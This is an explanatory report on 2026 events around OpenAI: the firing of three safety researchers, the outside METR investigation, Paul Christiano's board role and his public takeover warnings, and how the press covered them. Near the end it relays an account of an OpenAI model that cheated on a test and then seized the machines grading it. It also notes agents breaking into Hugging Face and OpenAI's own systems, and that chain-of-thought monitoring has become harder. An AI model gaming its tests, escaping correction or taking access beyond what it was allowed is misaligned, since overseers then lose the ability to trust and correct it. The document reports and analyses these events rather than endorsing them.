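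Aschenbrenner later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had received a formal warning after sending some directors a memo about OpenAI's weak security, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said that raising concerns had not led to his departure.

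That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company in the spring, told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also thought OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Complaints about fear of speaking out therefore predated 2026, when three more researchers lost their jobs.

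### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported their departure. A week later, the three published a letter and OpenAI replied.

All three worked on safety. Korbak studied whether people can monitor AI models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He investigated why this had become harder with models like Astra, and he was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that examined the Hugging Face attack. Balesni tested models for misalignment and helped investigate the attack. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety can catch up. OpenAI used the word in the title of its August post about its first training pause, which it published about six weeks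 before firing her.

OpenAI's general explanation for the firings was always that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. The company wrote on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the firings were about safety or speaking out. The company told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct, but it has not publicly described any violation.

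The researchers gave three different accounts, which the table compares with what OpenAI has said.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |
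| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Wang's case may have little to do with speaking out. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the executive's messages appeared in Wang's own inbox with nothing to mark them as someone else's. They say she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is all that happened, dismissal seems very harsh. OpenAI says each of them broke its policies more than once, so it presumably believes there was more to Wang's case.

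### The role of METR

OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack. An investigation like this needs an insider who can find the relevant records and explain them. That person repeatedly has to decide how much to say, because withholding information that helps explain the attack weakens the investigation, but revealing details of OpenAI's technology that the investigators don't need may breach confidentiality.

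Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be accurate. The company may believe that he told METR something he shouldn't have, in which case his contact with METR and his handling of information would be the same offence. They would then disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

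OpenAI's statements don't settle how much METR had to do with the firings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI also said that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, as paraphrased in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). That wording suggests that work with the evaluator was part of the problem. METR declined to comment to NPR.

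The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI denied this, and so far its conduct supports the denial. The embedded assessments it announced in November include METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni helped found. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired the three to get rid of outside auditors, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the company treated them fairly.

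Balesni's outside contacts, by contrast, were part of an effort to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. On 1 September *The Information* had published a story about a technique behind Astra that raised concerns about such monitoring, and rumours at OpenAI apparently connected the three to the story. They denied being the source and pointed out that the story had damaged their negotiations with other companies. That is a sensible argument that they had no motive to leak, but it doesn't rule out that they did.

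### The fear of a chilling effect

The three wrote that their abrupt dismissal, without a clear explanation, had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now end a career, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Wang publicly warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next."

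Unclear rules can silence people more than strict ones. If OpenAI bans its staff from sharing model designs with METR, they can still talk freely about everything else, but if it fires someone who talked to METR without saying what that person did wrong, cautious staff may avoid METR altogether. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, including the researchers' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but its silence can have this effect whether or not the dismissals were justified.

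The effect is hard to measure from outside, because employees who don't complain may be afraid to or may have no complaints. There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerates open disagreement. The July petition calling for pacing had 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, none of whom is publicly known to have lost their job for signing. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

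Signing a petition, though, carries different risks from talking privately to an auditor. Hundreds of people sign the same public statement, which contains no secrets. An engineer who tells an auditor that a monitor wasn't running acts alone and probably discloses confidential information. Auditors and overseers depend on these disclosures, and the three dismissals are more likely to discourage them than to discourage petitions.

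The law protects such an engineer only partly. California's AI safety law, SB 53, forbids large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to staff who talk to a private body like METR. Otherwise, employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason.

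### The letter to the safety committee

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the SSC, which Christiano had joined about four weeks earlier, as well as to the company's Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to write clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

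OpenAI's known replies came from the company, through its social media account, statements to journalists and the unnamed research leader's memo. The Foundation's board, the SSC and Christiano are not known to have commented publicly on the dismissals. It is also not known whether any of them approved the dismissals beforehand, investigated them afterwards or replied to the letter privately.

The letter says that Balesni pursued his work with other companies "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives, but it doesn't name the directors. Altman is a director, and Christiano had joined the board only in September, so there is no reason to assume that Balesni meant Christiano. The three also mentioned a rumour that someone had shared a "board-level memo". They said OpenAI had never raised it with them and that they believed the rumour was based on a mistake.

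The SSC would normally have no role in hiring and firing, but it oversees safety practices and relies on staff to learn what those practices are. An employee who is afraid to tell METR about a problem might be just as afraid to tell Christiano. The committee could reasonably have asked to see the investigation's findings, and the Foundation's agreed access to OpenAI's employees would have let it interview colleagues of the people involved.

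Christiano may have done this. Personnel investigations are confidential, and commenting on one could have exposed the company to a lawsuit. He also has a history with METR, so a colleague might have suggested that he stay out of it. But critics of his appointment had predicted that he would speak candidly about AI in general and say little about particular decisions at OpenAI, and his public silence here fits that prediction.

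### How Christiano's position differs

Christiano is much harder to dismiss than Korbak, Wang or Balesni were. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting, after which a guard took his badge and walked him out. A manager can't do that to a director, and removing Christiano would probably take a majority of the Foundation's board, where Altman has only one vote.

OpenAI also has little financial leverage over Christiano. He says he owns no shares in the company, and his old non-disparagement agreement probably has little force. Toner had no shares either, which left her free to vote against Altman in 2023 but gave her no influence over the hundreds of employees who owned shares.

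Another difference is that the dispute over the three researchers is about confidential information, whereas Christiano has offered forecasts and arguments that he supports with public evidence. He is protected as long as he relies on public evidence, which is easier for a director giving a lecture than for an engineer whose job is to explain internal records to an auditor. His freedom to speak in November is therefore poor evidence that an OpenAI employee could safely disclose a specific failure.

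Toner is the closer comparison, because she was a director who used only public material. By Altman's standard in 2023, Christiano's words should have been far more damaging than hers. She wrote that a product launch had encouraged corner-cutting, while he has said that OpenAI and its competitors are not on track to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. No attempt to remove him is publicly known.

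OpenAI has changed in ways that may account for this. The Foundation recruited Christiano as an independent voice, while Toner's criticism apparently took Altman by surprise. In September Altman promised auditors the kind of access employees have, and after the Hugging Face attack he could hardly dismiss warnings about AI agents as eccentric. Christiano also has not said publicly that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI, the comparison that made Toner's paper so awkward. Removing him now, while California is suing the company, would look terrible.

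### The board since 2023

In 2023 a single board of six governed both the nonprofit and its business, and half of its members were company executives. The Foundation's board now has eleven members, and Altman is the only executive. Only he and D'Angelo were directors when the board fired Altman.

Toner could vote directly on whether Altman kept his job, but Christiano has no vote on the PBC's board, which normally makes that decision. To have Altman removed, he would have to persuade five of the PBC's nine directors, or a majority of the Foundation's board to replace them.

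Christiano does have options that Toner lacked. A director who distrusts what managers say about a system can now ask the SSC, which did not exist in 2023, to delay it, without forcing employees to choose between the board and the chief executive. After WilmerHale's review, OpenAI also created an anonymous hotline for employees, which could give directors information they would otherwise miss.

The pressures that defeated the board in 2023 still exist. Microsoft, employees and other investors own most of the company, and its researchers can still leave for a competitor. But the staff may be less united. In 2023 more than nine in ten backed the chief executive against the board. In 2026, 394 employees, a minority of a much larger workforce, signed the petition for pacing, asking for something close to what Christiano wants.

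## How the November warnings were received

The public response to Christiano's November 2026 warnings came mostly from journalists, bloggers and other AI safety researchers. Many of them took the warnings seriously, but writers at Gizmodo and Futurism asked why he would help to run OpenAI if he believed them. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have reprimanded him, as Sam Altman did Helen Toner in 2023 for criticising the company in print.

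### The headlines

The first reports appeared on 11 November, the day of the last lecture, and the podcast interview prompted more the following week. Wilkins made the worst mistake, in Futurism, by attributing Buck Shlegeris's "dead or enslaved" estimate to Christiano. A day later, 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026) repeated the mistake for Ukrainian readers.

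The table compares seven headlines from that week with what Christiano said.

| Date | Writer or outlet | Headline | Christiano's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Gibbs, Newsweek | An AI accident is the "most likely reason you will die" | He thought this was true of "most people in this room" |
| 12 November | Wells, in a newsletter | AI "will probably kill most of us" | An AI accident is the likeliest cause of death for most of the audience |
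| 12 November | Dellinger, Gizmodo | An AI accident is "the most likely thing to kill" the audience | The same, but only for most of them |
| 16 November | Wilkins, Futurism | The public could be "dead or enslaved" in one year | He saw "meaningful risk" of a takeover in six to 12 months |
| 17 November | Constantin, The Next Web | The risk of a takeover next year is about 10% | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
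| 17 November | 24 Канал | Within a year we may be enslaved or dead | As for Futurism |
| 18 November | EconoTimes | The three-year odds are near 50% if labs fail to take "proactive steps" | "Something like a coin flip" if companies build as fast as they can |

Newsweek took a claim about one audience and, by writing "you," applied it to every reader. An 85-year-old American, for example, can expect to live about six more years, which leaves little time for an AI accident to kill them before heart disease or cancer does.

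The headline on Wells's newsletter wrongly presents the most likely cause of death as a probable one. For example, a listener might have a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, 20% of dying from heart disease, 20% from cancer, and 35% from dozens of other causes combined. The AI accident is then the most likely cause, but the listener has a 75% chance of dying of something else.

Gizmodo also gave its article a second title, *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*. The title fairly reflects part of what Christiano said, but he had added that "much of the risk is further out", which Wells quoted and Dellinger left out. Wilkins wrote that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", a timeframe Christiano had not given.

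Constantin's report was the most careful. It named the Foundation and its safety committee in the first sentence, put Christiano's statement that he spoke as a private citizen directly under the headline, and kept the conditions he attached to his higher estimates.

### The weight of his title

Five of the seven headlines called Christiano an "OpenAI board member". Gibbs, Dellinger and Wilkins each mentioned the Foundation or the nonprofit in the text, but none explained that he has no vote on the company's board. 24 Канал went further, describing him in a photo caption as one of OpenAI's leaders.

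The coverage of Shlegeris gives a rough idea of how much Christiano's board title mattered. Shlegeris's 20% estimate was twice Christiano's for the same period, although it covered more than a takeover. Gizmodo included his post in the second half of an article about Christiano, along with a post by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. Futurism used Shlegeris's words as its headline only after Wilkins had linked them to an OpenAI director. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano also had a famous host and three evenings on stage.

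Specialists relied less on Christiano's position on the board. Häggström called him one of the world's most respected and qualified AI safety researchers and mentioned his government work, but not his board seat.

Häggström was right to rest the forecast on that experience, all of which Christiano had before he joined the board. His board seat makes his warning more credible in one respect, because a director who alarms customers and regulators has something to lose. But it can also make readers think that OpenAI's board shares his view. He tried to prevent this on the podcast by saying that he spoke for himself, but Gibbs, Dellinger and Wilkins included no such caveat when they wrote about the lectures.

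### Commentators who took it seriously

Wells, a Canadian political journalist, is the best example of someone outside the field being affected by the lectures. He began his account of them with "It's hard to believe I'm writing this." He wrote that he had already been reading about the risks of AI, but that Christiano and Hinton made them feel "more real and urgent".

Häggström had written a week before the podcast that he was shortening his timelines again, and he said the interview gave him more reason to do so. He was particularly worried that OpenAI and Anthropic had little plan beyond hoping that AI systems would solve alignment for them.

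On 20 November Mowshowitz published a long summary of the interview and told readers that Christiano's content was more important than his own commentary. He thought a significant slowdown was unlikely, so he used the estimate that assumed none, a risk of more than 10% within a year. The figure would be lower for a reader who expects companies or governments to be more cautious.

Mowshowitz also wrote that even people who had expected fast progress, himself included, had underestimated it. He found Christiano's views remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, except for the timing. This similarity counts against the idea that Christiano changed his views to suit his new position.

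These commentators' views are not independent. Häggström and Mowshowitz were already worried, and both were responding to Christiano's arguments. Lifland had been reviewing new research on how AI speeds up its own development, the same kind of evidence Christiano cited. If that evidence turned out to be weak, several of them would have to revise their estimates.

### The CNN interview

Anderson Cooper interviewed Christiano on CNN around 24 November. *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim* (Hopkins, 2026) retold the interview as a murder mystery for a political newsletter. Hopkins mostly paraphrases and openly believes Christiano, so the details of the interview are less certain than those of the podcast.

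Cooper began by reading out Christiano's claims about the audience's most likely cause of death and the high risk of a takeover within three years. Christiano stood by both, and again said he was speaking as a researcher and a citizen. He told Cooper that AI had recently achieved in a few weeks what human mathematicians might do in a decade, and asked what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way.

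The most important addition was his description of the July attack. According to Hopkins, Christiano said that an OpenAI model cheated on a test, concluded that it would probably be punished, and launched a cyber operation to seize the machines grading it. He called this a miniature of the whole problem. He feared that a system caught cheating would learn that it had to get away with it for longer next time.

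This account goes further than OpenAI's July explanation that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. An agent that seizes the grader because it expects punishment is already treating people's ability to correct it as an obstacle, which is much closer to the takeover Christiano describes than stealing answers, perhaps only to pass. The two accounts may concern different parts of the incident, since agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Hopkins does not report how Christiano knew the agents' motive, which is much harder to establish than the break-in itself.

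Christiano also told Cooper that outsiders know very little about what AI companies are building, how secure it is, or what would prevent an accident. The complaint is striking because he sits on the committee that oversees safety at one of those companies. The embedded assessments OpenAI announced eight days earlier may help, but the assessors are private bodies, and the government would still depend on what the assessors can publish.

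The title helped persuade Hopkins. He told readers that the call was "coming from inside the house" and that they should pressure their elected leaders.

### The sceptics

Cooper also raised the argument, from someone Hopkins calls only "the Chipmaker", that AI is just software and that companies have every incentive to behave well. The description fits Jensen Huang, who built Nvidia into the dominant maker of AI chips. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (23 July 2026), Huang had called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". He wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy, because an overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive position.

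Huang spoke almost four months before the lectures, so he was not replying to Christiano. Christiano did reply to Huang's argument on CNN, saying that "we absolutely do not know" exactly what happens inside these systems. That answers the first half of the argument, because calling something software is reassuring only if people understand what it will do, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also software.

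Companies have strong incentives to avoid accidents, which drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. But a company that caused a global catastrophe would bear only a tiny part of the harm, while keeping most of the profit from getting ahead. Its incentive to be careful is therefore weakest, relative to the damage, for the disasters that most worry Christiano.

Ege Erdil came closest to an expert rebuttal in the weeks after the podcast, when he gave much lower odds of an intelligence explosion. Gibbs, Dellinger and Wilkins, the journalists who covered the lectures, quoted nobody who thought a takeover unlikely, and the two other experts in Dellinger's article were very alarmed. Wilkins was dismissive but did not argue that Christiano was wrong. He called the lecture "bizarre" and wrote that the remarks would be at home on LessWrong, which he described as a community of cynics.

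### Politicians and OpenAI

No elected politician is known to have responded publicly to the November warnings. California's lawsuit quoted Christiano's September statement, and the state must have prepared the case before the interview.

Trump, who Christiano had said in Toronto would be powerless to stop a takeover, publicly supported Huang, a prominent sceptic, that month. CBS News' *Trump faces scrutiny over support for Jensen Huang, Putin G20 invite* (2026) reported that Trump had pushed Nvidia to reinstate Huang as chief executive. Trump's support for Huang's return to the job is poor evidence of what he thinks of Christiano's forecast.

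Altman, Bret Taylor, Zico Kolter and the other directors have made no known public comment on Christiano's November warnings. The articles in Newsweek, Gizmodo and Futurism include no response from OpenAI and no mention of a request for one.

OpenAI had come closest to taking a position on such warnings seven months earlier, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April. The authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would cause human extinction. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Fortune, 2026).

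Lehane's concern is a good reason to be precise about such warnings, though he was not talking about Christiano, and a warning can be true even if a violent person believes it. Christiano gave time periods and conditions for his estimates and proposed that companies slow down, but a frightened reader of Futurism's headline would have learned only that an OpenAI director expected to see people dead or enslaved within a year.

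OpenAI may have stayed silent because Christiano said he was speaking for himself, which left the company no need to correct him, and because a public reply would have drawn more attention to the warning. Some of his colleagues may also agree with much of what he said. The silence does not rule out a private dispute, since Altman's reprimand of Toner was private at first.

### The charge of inconsistency

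Dellinger wrote that Christiano's remark about the audience's deaths made one want to ask "why they are continuing to build the death machine". He argued that if Christiano believed OpenAI's technology could destroy humanity, it was fair to expect more from him than warnings and promises of better oversight. He compared the situation to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram, and asked when Christiano would pull the lever.

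Wilkins was harsher, comparing Christiano to Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2* whose work leads to a machine uprising. He imagined Dyson finding this out and still going to the office, and asked why researchers who believed such things would not "spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls".

Both writers exaggerate Christiano's part in OpenAI's work. He does not build the company's models or manage the people who do. Wilkins credited him with "decision-making power at one of the top AI labs", but he has no vote on the company's board.

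Christiano's own reasoning also implies that sabotage would fail. OpenAI would repair the damage and have him arrested, and its competitors would carry on. Other companies would then be less willing to give safety researchers access to their systems. The fact that he hasn't sabotaged OpenAI is therefore not evidence that he doubts his warning.

A more reasonable demand is that Christiano resign. His main reply is in his September statement, where he said he hoped to help OpenAI reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the danger is great has more reason to want influence over it. If his presence lowered the risk of takeover from 10% to 9.9%, few other jobs could do as much good. But if his reputation helped OpenAI avoid scrutiny and so raised the risk to 10.1%, he would do just as much harm. The size of the danger makes his decision important but doesn't show whether he should resign.

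His defenders can add that a less worried person would take his place. In Toronto, though, Christiano blamed the race between companies on people who think "if I don't do this, someone else will", which is the same reasoning. A company that reasons this way goes on to build the dangerous system, but a director may make the system safer, so the defence works only if he gets something changed.

A safety inspector at a nuclear plant is a better comparison than Dyson. If she thought the reactor had a 10% chance of melting down within a year, people wouldn't find it odd that she still went to work. They would expect her to try to get it shut down, and to speak out if the managers refused.

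Christiano has done some of this in public. In Toronto he called for a slowdown, and on the podcast he called for a halt to better training methods. Neither Dellinger nor Wilkins mentioned those proposals. The proposals partly answer Dellinger's complaint, because a director who calls for his own organisation to stop does more than promise better oversight. But Christiano has far more influence in the committee than on a podcast, and the public does not know whether he has asked the committee to stop anything.

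Dellinger's question about the lever is therefore the best part of the criticism. Christiano is not known to have said what would make him resign or ask the committee to halt a training run. He has reasons not to, since managers could stay just inside any limit he announced, and a precise limit might depend on confidential test results. But without an announced limit, outsiders can't tell whether he is waiting for the right moment or will never act. Nobody can yet judge his work on the committee by his own standard of externally verifiable results.

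His forecast also makes waiting risky. If AI could advance too quickly for developers to respond, a director could also have no time to recognise when to resign, or to make his resignation matter. If he is right, he should decide in advance what he would do, even if he keeps the decision private.

### The suspicion of advertising

Some critics of the AI industry have long suspected that talk of doom is a form of advertising. In their view, a product that might overthrow a government must be very valuable, so investors will want a share of the company that makes it. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Christiano spoke, so this would have been an obvious suspicion to raise.

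No named critic is known to have made this accusation against him over the November warnings. Dellinger made a related point about the researchers he had quoted, saying that some work for nonprofits that need money and that "urgency can be a great fundraiser", though he thought it might be too cynical to dwell only on that. The remark could apply to Christiano, since he heads the Alignment Research Center. But his concern about AI takeover predates the centre, and in November he proposed that companies slow down, not that anyone fund alignment research.

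His message would be a strange advertisement for OpenAI, since he called for the company to halt some of its most valuable research and complained about its poor security. A warning can still help sales unintentionally. An investor might take a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year to mean enormous profits, but would have to ignore the rest of his argument, that the company would probably lose control of what it had built.

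People whose job is to promote the industry don't seem to regard such warnings as good publicity. Huang, whose company sells AI chips, feared that talk of catastrophe would slow the adoption of AI, and OpenAI's policy chief thought some of it was irresponsible.
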